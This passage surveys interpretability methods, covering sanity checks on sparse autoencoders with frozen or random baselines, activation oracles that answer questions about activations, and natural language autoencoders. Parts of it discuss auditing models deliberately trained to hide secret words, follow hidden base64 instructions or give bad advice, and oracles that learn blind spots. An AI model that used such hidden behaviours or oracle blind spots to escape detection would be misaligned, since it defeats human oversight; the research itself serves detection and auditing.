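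The 9% were almost all among the most frequent features, so the result is less bad than it sounds. Frequencies ranged from about 1 activation in 16 to 1 in 316,000, spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, so the most frequent 9% of features account for about 59% of all occurrences. An autoencoder can therefore explain much of the variance while missing the rare features. But this doesn't explain the result for equal frequencies, where BatchTopK and JumpReLU must have reconstructed the activations from directions other than the true ones.

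Korznikov and colleagues suspect the training objective, which rewards any sparse reconstruction whether or not it uses the true features. But TopK succeeds even though it also minimizes reconstruction error with a limited number of latents, so how an architecture enforces sparsity evidently matters too.

They also argue that if autoencoders fail on such simple data, more realistic data is unlikely to help. The data are simple because features occur independently, but many features are active at once for the number of dimensions. Two unrelated directions in 100 dimensions have a typical cosine similarity of 0.1, so 19 other active features disturb a simple readout of one feature by about √19 × 0.1 ≈ 0.44 times its strength. If Gemma-2-2B had 160 random features active in its 2,304 dimensions, the disturbance would be about 0.26 times the feature's strength, so the artificial problem may be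 harder than the real one in this respect.

The ranking was similar on SynthSAEBench, a benchmark with correlated and hierarchical features. Korznikov and colleagues measured the average cosine similarity between learned and true features at two levels of sparsity. TopK reached 0.64 and 0.83. The other architectures stayed between 0.31 and 0.50, although all of them explained at least 77% of the variance.

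Other artificial tests found even worse recovery. *A Dominant Diffuse Phase in the Sparse Autoencoder Phase Diagram* (2026) reports that ordinary ReLU autoencoders on 256 features in 64 dimensions achieved near-perfect reconstruction but recovered none of the features. New random starts and twice as many training updates made no difference. *Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* (2026) describes a test with 500 features in 64 dimensions, where 50 of the features affected the output. None of the 24 autoencoders had a direction that matched any of those 50, even at a threshold of 0.3.

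Recovering a feature also requires a latent that activates when the feature is present. *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation* (2026) points out that a latent's decoder direction can match a feature even if the encoder never activates the latent when that feature is present. SynthSAEBench therefore also compares when a latent is active with when the feature is. Korznikov and colleagues report only the match between directions, so even the features TopK recovered may not all have latents that detect them.

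### Freezing the decoder or the encoder

Korznikov and colleagues built three baselines by restricting either the encoder or the decoder.

The frozen decoder keeps its directions at their random starting values, and only the encoder is trained. The soft-frozen decoder can change during training, but each direction must keep a cosine similarity of at least 0.8 with its starting value. The frozen encoder keeps its random weights, so training adjusts only the activation thresholds and the decoder.

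They trained these baselines and ordinary autoencoders on 500 million tokens of web text, using layers 12 and 19 of Gemma-2-2B and layer 16 of Llama-3-8B. The dictionaries had 73,728 latents for Gemma and 131,072 for Llama. The starting values, data order and training settings were the same within each comparison.

The published comparison uses three kinds of score. The interpretability score is the detection accuracy of GPT-4o-mini's descriptions of 200 randomly chosen latents. Sparse probing finds the dictionary latent that best separates examples of a concept, such as positive and negative reviews, and trains a probe on it alone. Causal editing uses RAVEL, a benchmark of facts about entities. For "Paris is in France", the tester learns which latents to replace with their values for "Tokyo". A good edit makes the model place Paris in Japan without changing other facts, such as the language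 people speak in Paris. The score is the average of the success rate for the intended change and the rate at which other facts stay unchanged.

In the abstract, the baselines score 0.87 for interpretability, 0.69 for sparse probing and 0.73 for causal editing, against 0.90, 0.72 and 0.72 for full training. The interpretability and causal editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the sparse probing figure comes from the frozen decoder. The body of the paper gives the interpretability figure as 0.88. The table shows the results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, with 160 latents active on average.

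| Autoencoder | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Causal editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

No baseline matched full training on every measure. The frozen decoder was close on probing but far behind on causal editing, and the soft-frozen decoder had the opposite pattern. The frozen decoder also still reflected some information about Gemma's real activations. Its random directions were drawn from a distribution with the same covariance, so they favoured the directions in which those activations vary most. When the directions were drawn uniformly instead, its explained variance was only 0.430.

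Guessing scores 0.5 on the probing task, so some of the gaps are larger than they look. With one latent, the frozen decoder kept about 87% of the trained autoencoder's advantage over guessing, and the frozen encoder kept about 62%. Single-latent probing is also noisy. On the same layer of Gemma, Chanin found that two single runs must differ by at least 0.035 for the difference to be reliable, and the frozen decoder and full training differ by 0.029. With five latents, the threshold falls to 0.012, and the gap of 0.052 clearly exceeds it.

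Korznikov and colleagues trained each autoencoder with three seeds and tested whether full training beat the frozen versions. Each score had 30 comparisons, covering both architectures, all three layers and two ways of drawing the random values. Full training was significantly better in all 30 for explained variance, 21 for single-latent probing and 20 for causal editing. Against the soft-frozen decoder, it was significantly better in two of six comparisons for probing and none of six for causal editing. Against the other frozen versions, it was significantly better in 19 of 24 for probing and 20 of 24 for causal editing. Most of the evidence that random parts do as well as learned ones therefore comes from the soft-frozen decoder. With only three seeds, however, a real difference can easily fail to reach significance.

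Trained and frozen autoencoders score alike on causal editing in the other two layers because hardly any edits work, so these results don't support much of a conclusion. An edit that changes nothing would score 0.5, the average of 0 for the intended change and 1 for leaving other facts alone. In layer 19 of Gemma, every autoencoder scored between 0.491 and 0.512. On Llama, the trained autoencoder scored 0.527, and one of the frozen decoders scored 0.485 even though it explained none of the variance and did no better than guessing on the probing tasks.

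### Which part a score depends on

Interpretability and probing scores use only the activity of the latents, which the encoder computes. The decoder affects this activity only by influencing what the encoder learns. When the decoder is frozen or soft-frozen, the encoder is still learned, so the frozen encoder is the stricter baseline for these two scores.

It did worse, though still better than one might expect from random weights. About 30% of its latents had interpretability scores above 0.7, whereas the trained autoencoder's average score was 0.90. One of its better latents responded to the names of sports teams. Soft-frozen decoders had latents for words expressing kindness and for phrases about future deadlines. Korznikov and colleagues picked these examples from the highest-scoring latents, so they don't show that such latents are typical.

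Korznikov and colleagues explain these results by the size of the dictionary. Among tens of thousands of random latents, some will line up with any given concept by chance. This explains the sparse probing results, because sparse probing searches for the best latent. But it doesn't explain the interpretability score, which comes from latents chosen at random, because a larger dictionary doesn't make a typical latent easier to describe.

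The trained language model better explains those scores. Gemma has learned to give similar activations to texts with similar meanings, so the group of texts whose activations lie furthest along a random direction may well have something in common. The description of a latent with a random direction can therefore be true, and can even reflect something that Gemma learned, although the autoencoder's training contributed only a threshold.

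*Causal Dimensionality of Transformer Representations* replaces parts of an autoencoder after training, without letting the rest adapt, and counts the latents with a substantial estimated effect on the model's output. The trained autoencoder had 328 such latents. A random decoder lowered the count to 225, and shuffling the trained decoder's directions among the latents lowered it to 170. A random encoder raised it to 3,040, so a high count does not by itself show that an autoencoder is good. The count rose because nearly all the latents became active and each one fed into a meaningful decoder direction.

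### What a cosine similarity of 0.8 allows

The soft-frozen decoder matched full training most closely, so it matters whether its directions are still random. A cosine similarity of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37°. A direction at that limit can be written as

d = 0.8u + 0.6v

where u is the random starting direction and v is any direction perpendicular to it. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, that leaves 2,303 dimensions for training to choose v from.

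Suppose a feature has the direction f. In so many dimensions, f will be almost exactly perpendicular to u, so training can set v = f, which gives the latent a cosine similarity of 0.6 with the feature. Two random directions in this space typically have a similarity of about 0.02, and even the best match for f among all 73,728 starting directions would have a similarity of only about 0.09. Training can therefore turn every latent a long way towards a feature without breaking the constraint.

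Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance that any latent in the soft-frozen decoder can point exactly at a given feature is less than 10⁻³¹⁵. They infer that the decoder must succeed by combining directions that are nearly fixed and random. The calculation is right, but it only rules out an exact match. A similarity of 0.6 between a latent and a feature would still be far beyond chance, even though it would not count as recovery in their test on artificial data.

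They also tried tighter constraints on layer 12 of Gemma. The table also includes the frozen decoder with evenly drawn starting directions, which corresponds to a required similarity of 1. The second column gives the largest possible size of the learned part, which is 0.6 in the formula above.

| Required similarity with the start | Largest learned part | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Causal editing |
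|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (fully trained) | – | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
| 0.90 | 0.44 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Korznikov and colleagues stress how little the probing and editing scores changed between 0.80 and 0.95. The last row, however, suggests that causal editing depends largely on the small part of the decoder that is still learned at 0.95. Tightening the constraint from none to 0.95 lowered the editing score by 0.039, and removing the remaining freedom lowered it by another 0.119. Explained variance shows the same pattern. For these two measures, the soft-frozen decoder is therefore better described as a restricted learned decoder than as a random one. Freedom in the decoder made no consistent difference to probing, as expected, since the probing score doesn't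 use the decoder.

The soft-frozen result still matters to people who use individual latents. When a direction has moved as far as the constraint allows, 64% of its squared length still comes from its random start. Someone who added this direction to Gemma's activations to steer its behaviour would be adding a mostly random vector, and neither the interpretability score nor the causal editing score detects this.

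### Lazy training

Korznikov and colleagues chose the soft-frozen design after watching an ordinary JumpReLU autoencoder train. After 5% of the training steps, it explained 80% of the variance, compared with 86% at the end, and most of its decoder directions had barely moved. After 10%, it explained 82%, and the similarities between its decoder directions and their starting directions were still concentrated near 0.8. They call this lazy training, a term from neural network theory for learning in which many tiny adjustments greatly reduce the error while every weight stays close to its initial value. In their account, an autoencoder fits its random starting directions to the task instead of discovering the features.

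*Null-Calibrated Evaluation of Sparse Autoencoder Decoder Reproducibility* reports that when training is short, reconstruction can seem to have converged while the similarity between decoder directions from different seeds is still within 1.5% of the level expected by chance. Reconstruction therefore becomes good before the seeds agree on directions.

The directions may still settle later in training. Korznikov and colleagues measured only the first tenth of training, and directions could keep moving after the error has levelled off. Gerasimov and colleagues found that the share of latents that reappear across seeds keeps growing during training, although more and more slowly. The autoencoders in the frozen comparison were trained on 500 million tokens, whereas Chanin trained some on the same layer for 1.5 billion, so longer training might have widened the gap between learned and frozen decoders.

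The agreement between seeds is also too high for lazy training to explain everything. If two latents from different seeds both turn as far towards the same feature f as the soft-frozen constraint allows, their directions are 0.8u₁ + 0.6f and 0.8u₂ + 0.6f. The random parts, u₁ and u₂, are unrelated, so the similarity is only 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.36. Yet 42% of the latents that Paulo and Belrose compared on Pythia 160M had a counterpart with a similarity of at least 0.7. Those latents could hardly have become so similar without moving further from their starts. Paulo and Belrose used another model and smaller dictionaries, so the proportion on Gemma may be different. Lazy training could still fairly describe the latents that only one seed finds.

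### From failing autoencoders to insufficient metrics

The first version of *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* concluded that current sparse autoencoders "do not reliably decompose models' internal mechanisms". A summary of the paper on Hugging Face more bluntly called them "barely better than random baselines". In the abstract for the 2026 machine-learning conference ICML, Korznikov and colleagues conclude only that current metrics are not enough to certify that an autoencoder has learned meaningful features. They also limit the claim about artificial data to three of the four architectures, whereas the earlier abstract applied it to autoencoders in general.

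The experiments support the revised conclusion much better. If a partly random autoencoder can reach a score, that score doesn't show that an ordinary one found the right features, though it may still have found them. Korznikov and colleagues don't always keep to this distinction. They found that TopK autoencoders with frozen parts also scored close to fully trained ones on Gemma, and they take this as a sign that TopK succeeded on artificial data because the data was simple. But if the scores can't detect feature learning, similar scores can't show that TopK failed to learn features on Gemma.

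They recommend that anyone proposing a new architecture also train the three baselines, with several seeds where possible, and look at the gap between the architecture and the baselines on each score separately instead of giving a single verdict. The advice is sound if the baseline randomizes the part that the score depends on.

A different kind of score can clearly separate learned decoders from random ones. Li (2026), in *Carrying Feature Ablations Across Sparse Autoencoder Seeds*, trained autoencoders on two image networks, DINOv2 and SigLIP, with five seeds in each of three settings. Li removed one latent's contribution from a layer and recorded how the network's output changed, then did the same with the best-matching latent from another seed. A pair passed if the squared difference between the two changes was at most a quarter of the squared size of the first. Depending on the setting,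 12% to 70% of pairs passed. When the second autoencoder had a frozen random decoder, none of the 3,200 pairs in each setting passed.

The zero is close to a geometric necessity. Li shows that, at the layer where the removal takes place, the relative difference between the two contributions is

1 + r² − 2rcρ

where c is the cosine similarity of the decoder directions, ρ measures how well the latents' activity agrees across the image, and r is the ratio of their overall strengths. Whatever r is, this can't fall below 1 − (cρ)², so a pair needs cρ of at least 0.87 to get down to a quarter. A random direction has almost no chance of that. Li's passing criterion applies to the network's output rather than to this layer, but the layer formula predicted the outcome wrongly for at most 1.3% of the trained pairs.

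Li's control therefore confirms that the test rejects arbitrary directions, which the interpretability score did not do reliably. Besides their decoders, the autoencoders also differed in how many latents were active at a time. In the middle layer of DINOv2, the number was 1,177 with random decoders and 552 with trained ones. A soft-frozen decoder would be a more demanding control. By the same formula, two soft-frozen decoders that had turned towards the same feature would have a similarity of 0.36. This is far below 0.87, so they would fail the test, even though a soft-frozen decoder equalled full training on causal editing in Gemma.

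## Language models that answer questions about activations, from 2024

A sparse autoencoder splits an activation into latents, which someone must then describe. An activation decoder skips that step. Researchers insert the studied model's activation into a second language model and ask it in English what the activation contains. The second model answers fluently whatever the activation contains, and it has extensive knowledge of the world, so a correct answer may come mostly from that knowledge rather than from the studied model.

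### How an activation enters the second model

Patchscopes and SelfIE, both from 2024, require no training. The researcher runs the studied model on a text and records its activation at the last token. The researcher then gives a decoder, usually a copy of the studied model, a prompt with a placeholder, such as "The official currency of x". As the decoder processes the prompt, the researcher replaces its activation at the placeholder with the recorded one, and the decoder completes the sentence. If the decoder belongs to another model family, the researcher first has to fit a linear map from the studied model's activations to the decoder's.

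Latent Interpretation Tuning (LIT), from the same year, gives the decoder the activations of every token at one layer and trains it to answer questions from a dataset called LatentQA. The dataset contains artificial conversations in which an assistant is instructed to behave in a certain way, for example like a pirate, and the questions ask about that behaviour. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (Li, Ceballos Arroyo and colleagues, 2026) reports that earlier work tested Patchscopes and LIT on facts about things that a text mentions, and SelfIE and LIT on finding harmful knowledge.

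Karvonen, Chua and colleagues (2025), in *Activation Oracles*, trained decoders on a broader mixture of about a million examples. They kept the LatentQA questions and added seven classification datasets, rewritten as questions such as "Is this sentiment positive?". About 600,000 of the examples come from a third task, context prediction, in which the oracle receives the activations of 1 to 20 consecutive tokens and must produce the tokens just before or after them. They tested the oracles mainly on secrets and behaviours that other researchers had trained into models.

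An activation oracle adds the recorded vector v to its own activation h at the placeholder, after matching the lengths:

h′ = h + ‖h‖ · v/‖v‖

If h is (3, 4), its length is 5, so v = (0, 2) and v = (0, 200) both give h′ = (3, 4) + 5 · (0, 1) = (3, 9). The oracle therefore receives only the direction of the recorded activation.

### Why random weights are hard to use here

A frozen test would give an oracle trained on a normal Llama the activations of a Llama with random weights. Matching the activations' lengths removes any difference in scale, but their directions are still unfamiliar to the oracle, so a changed answer would mean little, as with Phang and colleagues' masker. An unchanged answer is also hard to interpret, because oracles sometimes give stock replies. Jakkli, Rajamanoharan and Nanda (2026, *Current activation oracles are hard to use*) asked an oracle which number a trained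 model was about to output, and the oracle kept answering "10" or "12" whatever the arithmetic problem.

A refit test has the opposite weakness. The activations of a random transformer still identify the input tokens, as Heap and colleagues' single-token latents show. Zhang and Bowman also found that neighbouring words were easiest to read from untrained networks. Context prediction trains an oracle to recover this kind of information. A decoder refitted on a random Llama might recover the words "New Zealand" and supply "dollar" from its own training. It would then score well even though the random network has no information about currencies.

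A low score after refitting to a random network would also be ambiguous, because the decoder or its training could be at fault. Li and colleagues trained a LIT decoder based on Ministral, another 8-billion-parameter model, to read the activations of Llama 3.1 8B. Its accuracy on currencies was 0.00, compared with 0.79 for a decoder based on Llama, and it scored no higher than 0.20 on any of their six factual tasks. Llama can answer many of these questions, so the failure must come from the decoder or its training. Li and colleagues acknowledge that more training might have helped.

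No one seems to have published a test of these decoders on a studied model with random weights. The nearest equivalent to a noise test is in *Towards interpreting any residual stream direction by scaling activation inversion*, a 2026 paper on training a model to write texts that reproduce a given activation. The paper uses a random direction as the floor for its scores. It also compares against the language model without this training, with and without the inserted vector. Most other controls use a trained studied model and test what the decoder could have answered without access to that model's internal state.

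### A baseline that sees only the text

Li and colleagues call information privileged if one can get it from a model's internal states but not by prompting the model. Their first experiment tests whether common benchmarks require such information. Each item pairs a text that mentions something, such as a New Zealand coin, with a question about that thing. LIT and Patchscopes receive the activations for the text, while the input-only baseline, which is the same language model without decoder training, receives the text itself.

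An answer counts as correct if the right word appears in its first 20 tokens. The decoders' scores are averages over layers 1 to 15 of Llama 3.1 8B.

| Question | Items | LIT | Patchscopes | Input only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Currency of a country | 128 | 0.79 | 0.31 | 0.82 |
| Country a food comes from | 36 | 0.45 | 0.21 | 0.58 |
| Position an athlete plays | 1,344 | 0.66 | 0.41 | 0.59 |
| Sport an athlete plays | 1,088 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 0.76 |
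| Company behind a product | 864 | 0.67 | 0.32 | 0.67 |
| Constellation of a star | 176 | 0.41 | 0.28 | 0.43 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.38 | 0.64 |

On Ministral, the input-only baseline averaged 0.68, ahead of LIT (0.61) and Patchscopes (0.27).

LIT was significantly better than the baseline on the two questions about athletes. This could be because it extracted extra information from the activations, or because it learns to answer briefly, whereas an ordinary chat model often uses up its 20 tokens before it gives the answer. The Patchscopes average is less certain than the others. Li and colleagues inserted each activation into all 32 layers of the decoder in turn and counted the answer as correct if any of the 32 outputs was right. When they reran the same code in a different order, the average rose from 0.38 to 0.49.

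LIT never receives the text, so it must get at least the subject of the question from the activations, but it may not need anything more. The benchmark can't distinguish a decoder that finds the currency in Llama's activations from one that finds only the country there and supplies the currency from its own training.

### Recovering the text from the activations

The second explanation requires the activations to preserve the text. To test this, Li and colleagues trained inverters, models that reconstruct the input from layer 15 activations, on 8.8 million web passages. They scored the reconstructions with BLEU, which measures overlap in word sequences on a scale from 0 to 100. Given the activations of all the tokens, a Llama inverter scored 95 on the factual texts, which were not in its training data.

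The best inverter reached only 13 from a single activation. The reconstruction often kept the sentence's form but changed the names. For example, "after moving into Pizza Hut Park in 2005" became "after moving to the Emirates Stadium in 2005".

An ordinary Llama then answered the same questions using the reconstructed texts. It averaged 0.64, the same as LIT, with texts recovered from all the activations, and about 0.3 with texts recovered from one activation. Patchscopes scored 0.38 with its usual settings, but about 0.1 when limited to the same layer and a single insertion.

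This procedure passes only text to the answering model, so LIT's score on these benchmarks doesn't require privileged information. This result doesn't prove that LIT reconstructs the text internally. Training an inverter on a Llama with random weights would show how much of the result a refit test could reproduce, but Li and colleagues inverted only trained models.

### When the two models have learned different facts

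A better test uses facts that only the studied model has learned. Li and colleagues built such a test, PersonaQA, around 72 fictional people with six attributes each, including a country, a favourite food and a favourite sport. They fine-tuned the studied model on about 36,000 biographies and interviews, then recorded its activations for "My name is" followed by a person's name. The decoder had to state that person's attributes from the activations.

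In the first of three versions, the attributes fit the name, so Mohammad Aziz comes from Pakistan and likes cricket. The second shuffles the attributes among the people, so Aziz comes from France and likes skiing. The third invents everything, including the names. For example, Gravos Brixuna comes from Veloria and plays Zephyrball. The table gives Llama's average accuracy over the six attributes.

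| Facts taught to the studied model | Input only | Patchscopes | LIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plausible for the name | 0.15 | 0.23 | 0.33 |
| Shuffled | 0.01 | 0.12 | 0.04 |
| Invented | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The second version shows that LIT's clear lead over the input-only baseline on the first version came mostly from guessing based on the names, not from privileged information. When the studied model had learned the shuffled facts, LIT's answer was the country that model had learned for the person 3% of the time and the plausible country 94% of the time.

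Patchscopes seems to do better on shuffled facts, scoring 0.24 for sports and 0.27 for board games, but it gets 32 attempts, and there are few common sports and games to guess from. Li and colleagues gave an ordinary Llama 32 attempts without any activations, and it scored 0.19 on both.

Li and colleagues point out that the shuffled version resembles Hewitt and Liang's control tasks for probes. But here only the studied model learns the random labels, so a correct answer from the explainer has to come from the activations or from luck.

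The zeros for invented facts are harder to interpret. When prompted directly, the studied model could complete 50% to 92% of these facts, depending on the attribute, so it had learned them. But its activations for "My name is Gravos Brixuna" may contain little about Zephyrball, because that text doesn't ask about sports. In a larger version with 200 invented people and at most ten values per attribute, a linear probe on these activations averaged only 0.25.

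In that larger version, Li and colleagues also trained the decoder on 160 of the people and tested it on the other 40, whom only the studied model had learned about. LIT now averaged 0.24 and Patchscopes 0.35. Li and colleagues conclude that a decoder may need to have the same knowledge as the studied model before it can report that knowledge. The experiment doesn't settle whether the decoder read anything from the activations, because it had at least learned which countries and sports exist in the invented world and could have guessed among them. Guessing among ten equally common values would score 0.1 with one attempt and more with 32.

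The final experiment reversed the roles, so that the decoder had learned the invented facts and the studied model, an ordinary Llama, had not. Llama serves as a null model because it lacks these facts. Its activations are otherwise normal, so the test avoids the unfamiliar vectors that a random network would produce. A decoder that reported only the studied model's knowledge would score zero, but LIT averaged 0.27 and Patchscopes 0.37. Evidently the decoder took the name from the activations and supplied the facts from its own training.

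A related test by Li and colleagues shows that what the studied model has learned can have little effect on accuracy. They used a Patchscopes task that follows how a model recognizes a name over its first ten layers, again with shuffled facts. With an ordinary decoder, accuracy was 1% to 3% whether or not the studied model had learned the facts. When both the decoder and the studied model had learned them, accuracy was 19% to 35%.

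The question itself can also determine the answer. When a question about a New Zealand coin included the hint that the currency "must be" the shekel, LIT answered that it was.

### Secrets that are not in the prompt

Activation oracles succeed on some tasks where the text doesn't contain the answer. Karvonen and colleagues tested them on 20 versions of Gemma 2 9B that other researchers had fine-tuned for the game Taboo. Each version gives hints about one secret word without saying it. The oracle had been trained only on activations from the original Gemma. When given activations from a fine-tuned version and asked directly for the secret word, it answered correctly 21% of the time, compared with 4% for the best existing method that uses a model's internals.

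Neither text recovery nor general knowledge can easily account for the 21%. Without the activations, the oracle's input is the same for all 20 words, so it can be right at most one time in 20, or 5%. This limit on guessing comes from *Confidence and Calibration of Activation Oracles for Reliable Interpretation of Language Model Internals*, a 2026 paper with a similar set-up.

This experiment is in effect a frozen test, and the oracle's answer changes with the studied model's weights often enough to beat chance. The comparison works because the fine-tuned versions differ only slightly from the original, so their activations still resemble those the oracle was trained on. The same test can be run on decoders trained by reconstruction. *Selecting The Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, also from 2026, applies one such decoder, unchanged, to copies of a model that hide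 different words but receive the same text.

Karvonen and colleagues' other results are less clear-cut:

- One version of Llama 3.3 70B follows hidden instructions that arrive in its prompt in base64, a standard way of encoding text. The oracle identified them 59% of the time, compared with 52% for the best previous method based on internals. But a decoder that recovered the encoded text could decode it without any help from the studied model's later processing.
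- On their own shuffled version of PersonaQA, with 100 people, oracles for three open models averaged about 14%, compared with about 5% for the same models without oracle training. For Claude Haiku 3.5 the figure was 35%, but the different training mixtures did about equally well.
- For models fine-tuned on bad advice about finance, medicine or extreme sports, they gave the oracle the difference between the activations before and after fine-tuning. This removes much of what the prompt contributes. The oracle usually revealed the subject of the bad advice, about as well as an existing method that needs separate tuning for each model.

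The PersonaQA result bears most directly on the finding by Li and colleagues that their LIT decoder averaged 0.04 on shuffled facts. The trained oracles extracted some information that was only in the fine-tuned models' weights, but far less than those models could state themselves. When asked openly, the models gave over 80% of the facts correctly.

All of these models are artificial, and fine-tuning on a narrow task may leave an unusually strong trace in the activations. Karvonen and colleagues tried to reduce this effect by using Taboo models whose training data was 90% ordinary chat. Jakkli and colleagues still suspect the effect, because they found an oracle could detect a faint "pirate" vector added to a model's activations before the model's own text showed any sign of it. Success with a planted secret may therefore be weak evidence of how well an oracle can follow a model's ordinary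 reasoning.

### The same words with different activations

Jakkli and colleagues tested the oracle on ordinary reasoning, using pairs of problems that differed in one respect, such as whether a swimming-pool problem gave the pool's length and width or only its area. They collected 54 neutral phrases from the reasoning on complete problems, such as "No, because it's a", and inserted the same phrases into the reasoning on incomplete problems. The oracle therefore had to read identical tokens, but the studied model's internal state reflected a different problem. In 53 of 54 cases, the oracle gave the same verdict for both versions on whether information was missing. It never identified what was missing.

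This control addresses text recovery better than an input-only baseline does, because an answer based on the nearby words can't differ between the two versions. It assumes that the activations at those phrases register the missing information. Jakkli and colleagues didn't check this with a probe, so the studied model may not have represented the gap at that point.

The researchers also tested an oracle on subjects that are sensitive for the Chinese government, about which some Qwen models give false answers. They asked the oracle for the truth, and it answered as well or better when they removed the activations altogether. The oracle is a fine-tuned Qwen model that already knows the censored facts, and its training seems to have made it more likely to state them. The abstract of a later version, *Current Activation Oracles Are Hard to Use on Safety-Relevant Tasks*, lists both text recovery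 and the oracle's own knowledge as confounds.

On other tasks, oracles beat baselines that received the same tokens as text. When predicting the preceding tokens of a model's reasoning, an oracle had an F1 score of 0.45, compared with 0.20 for a language model given only the text. On multiple-choice questions about why a model had reconsidered an answer, the oracle scored 66% and the baseline scored 47%, but there were only 15 questions, so the difference is about three answers. An activation also contains information about earlier text that the baseline does not receive, so beating the baseline is not yet evidence of privileged information.

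When Jakkli and colleagues edited the earlier reasoning to give the model a different reason to reconsider, the oracle updated its answer correctly in 8 of 15 cases. Every time, the new answer repeated a word from just before the tokens the oracle was reading.

Some of these failures may come from how the researchers used the oracles. In *Building Better Activation Oracles*, Bauer, De Schamphelaere and colleagues (2026) found that oracles based on Qwen tend to answer "No" to everything. On a test for flattering answers, the original oracle was right 50% of the time, no better than chance, but its relative preference for "Yes" had an AUROC of 0.83. The bias toward "No" doesn't fully explain the earlier results, since Jakkli and colleagues had already measured AUROC on a similar task and found about 0.55 to 0.60. The original oracle also did better with more activations. In explaining why a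 model reconsidered, it scored 1.26 out of 5 from the last activation alone and 2.10 from the last 50, and the higher score beat that of a language model given the full text.

Bauer and colleagues built identical-token comparisons into a benchmark, AObench, and report a clear improvement on them after changing the training data, the choice of layers and the strength of the inserted vector. They also tried an especially demanding input-only baseline, a copy of the studied model trained on the oracle's tasks but given all the preceding text instead of activations. Because the copy can compute similar activations itself, comparing it with the oracle shows whether reading activations from outside adds anything. The two performed similarly, but the researchers ran this comparison only once, early in the project, and don't consider it strong evidence. Even if stronger evidence confirmed the result,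 oracles would still be useful for checking whether a particular activation contains some information, or for auditing a different model.

### Concepts that an oracle learns to leave out

In the successful Taboo tests, the oracle was trained on the original model rather than the one with the secret. Bersia and Gaintseva (2026), in *When Activation Oracles Learn Not to Read*, found that an oracle trained on the secretive model does worse. They fine-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B to hide one of five words, such as "leaf" or "moon", and trained a separate oracle on each version. The table shows the results for versions that give helpful hints and were fine-tuned only on data from the game.

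| Oracle trained on | Names the exact word | Names the word or something close |
|---|---|---|
| The original model | 94% | 99% |
| A model hiding a different word | 71% | 86% |
| A model hiding the same word | 35% | 51% |

The scores in the first row are high partly because the activations came from the model's replies, which could contain hints that even a decoder limited to recovering text could use. But the oracle trained on the original model still did well when the fine-tuned model had to write something uninformative. All the oracles did worse, and differed less, on models trained to refuse rather than give hints.

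The activations still contained the secret word. Bersia and Gaintseva could detect it inside the failing oracle with linear probes, and further tests traced the failure to the oracle's middle to late layers, where it turns the information it has extracted into an answer.

Fornasiere, Menon and colleagues found the same kind of blind spot in the 20 Gemma Taboo models and in small OLMo 2 models trained to favour Italian food or to dwell on military submarines. The oracle trained on an Italian-food model rarely detected the food preference but readily detected the focus on submarines, and the reverse was true of the submarine oracle.

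Fornasiere and colleagues suggest, as an intuition rather than a proof, that an oracle learns to ignore whatever is present throughout its training data. Suppose an activation has two components, one for the topic of the text and one for Italian food. For three texts, the ordinary model produces (1, 0), (−2, 0) and (3, 0), and the Italian-food model produces (1, 5), (−2, 5) and (3, 5). The training questions concern only the topic, so an oracle trained on the Italian-food model makes fewer mistakes if it ignores the 5, and it later reports nothing unusual. An oracle trained on the ordinary model has not learned to ignore that component, so a 5 can still affect its answer.

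The Taboo results may have a simpler explanation. The oracle starts as a copy of the model it reads, which has learned never to say the word, so the oracle may avoid saying it too. This can't explain the OLMo results, because those models were not trained to keep their preferences secret.

The blind spot makes a refit test of an activation oracle even harder to interpret. Retraining the oracle on another model also changes which concepts it ignores, so two oracles can give different answers about the same activation. A frozen oracle avoids this problem only if it was trained on a model without the behaviour being tested. Fornasiere and colleagues point out that such a model may not exist when the behaviour emerges during pretraining. They recommend also reporting how well an oracle works on the model it was trained from.

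## Natural language autoencoders trained from altered descriptions, 2026

A natural language autoencoder consists of a verbalizer, which describes an activation in English, and a reconstructor, which turns the description back into a vector. The closer this vector is to the original activation, the higher the verbalizer's reward. Unlike activation oracles, these autoencoders can be trained without questions whose answers researchers already know. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues trained them for three Claude models and released others for open models.

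Training needs initial descriptions, which Claude writes by guessing what the studied model might be thinking. A tester can replace these guesses with false ones and see whether training corrects them. Of the tests on this explainer, this is the closest to label randomization.

### From an activation to English and back

The verbalizer is a copy of the studied model. It receives a fixed prompt that asks for a description, and the rescaled activation replaces one token's embedding in that prompt. The reconstructor is another copy, cut off after the layer that the activation came from. It reads the description, and a learned linear map plus a constant converts the reconstructor's activation at the last token into the reconstruction.

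Unmodified copies don't work because the verbalizer, which has never received an activation in place of a word, writes nonsense. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore cut texts off at random points, gave the fragments to Claude Opus 4.5, and asked it for the four or five features that a language model would use to predict what comes next. Claude received only the text, not the activation. The researchers then trained the verbalizer to write Claude's description from the activation, and the reconstructor to produce the activation from the description.

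Fraser-Taliente and colleagues already used label randomization at this stage to tune how strongly to insert the activation. They trained verbalizers on correct and on randomized descriptions at several strengths, then chose the strength with the largest difference in final loss between the two. A large difference means that the verbalizer is using the activation and not just imitating Claude's style.

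The next stage is reinforcement learning, in which the verbalizer writes several descriptions of each activation h and training makes the better-scoring ones more likely. The reward is −‖h − ĥ‖², where ĥ is the vector rebuilt from a description. For vectors of length 1, this equals −2(1 − cos(h, ĥ)), so a perfect reconstruction scores 0 and a perpendicular one scores −2. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders* (Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues, 2026) gives this cosine form for the released models. The reconstructor trains at the same time to reduce the same error, and a penalty keeps the verbalizer's wording close to what it learned from Claude.

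The usual score is explained variance:

FVE = 1 − E‖h − ĥ‖² / E‖h − h̄‖²

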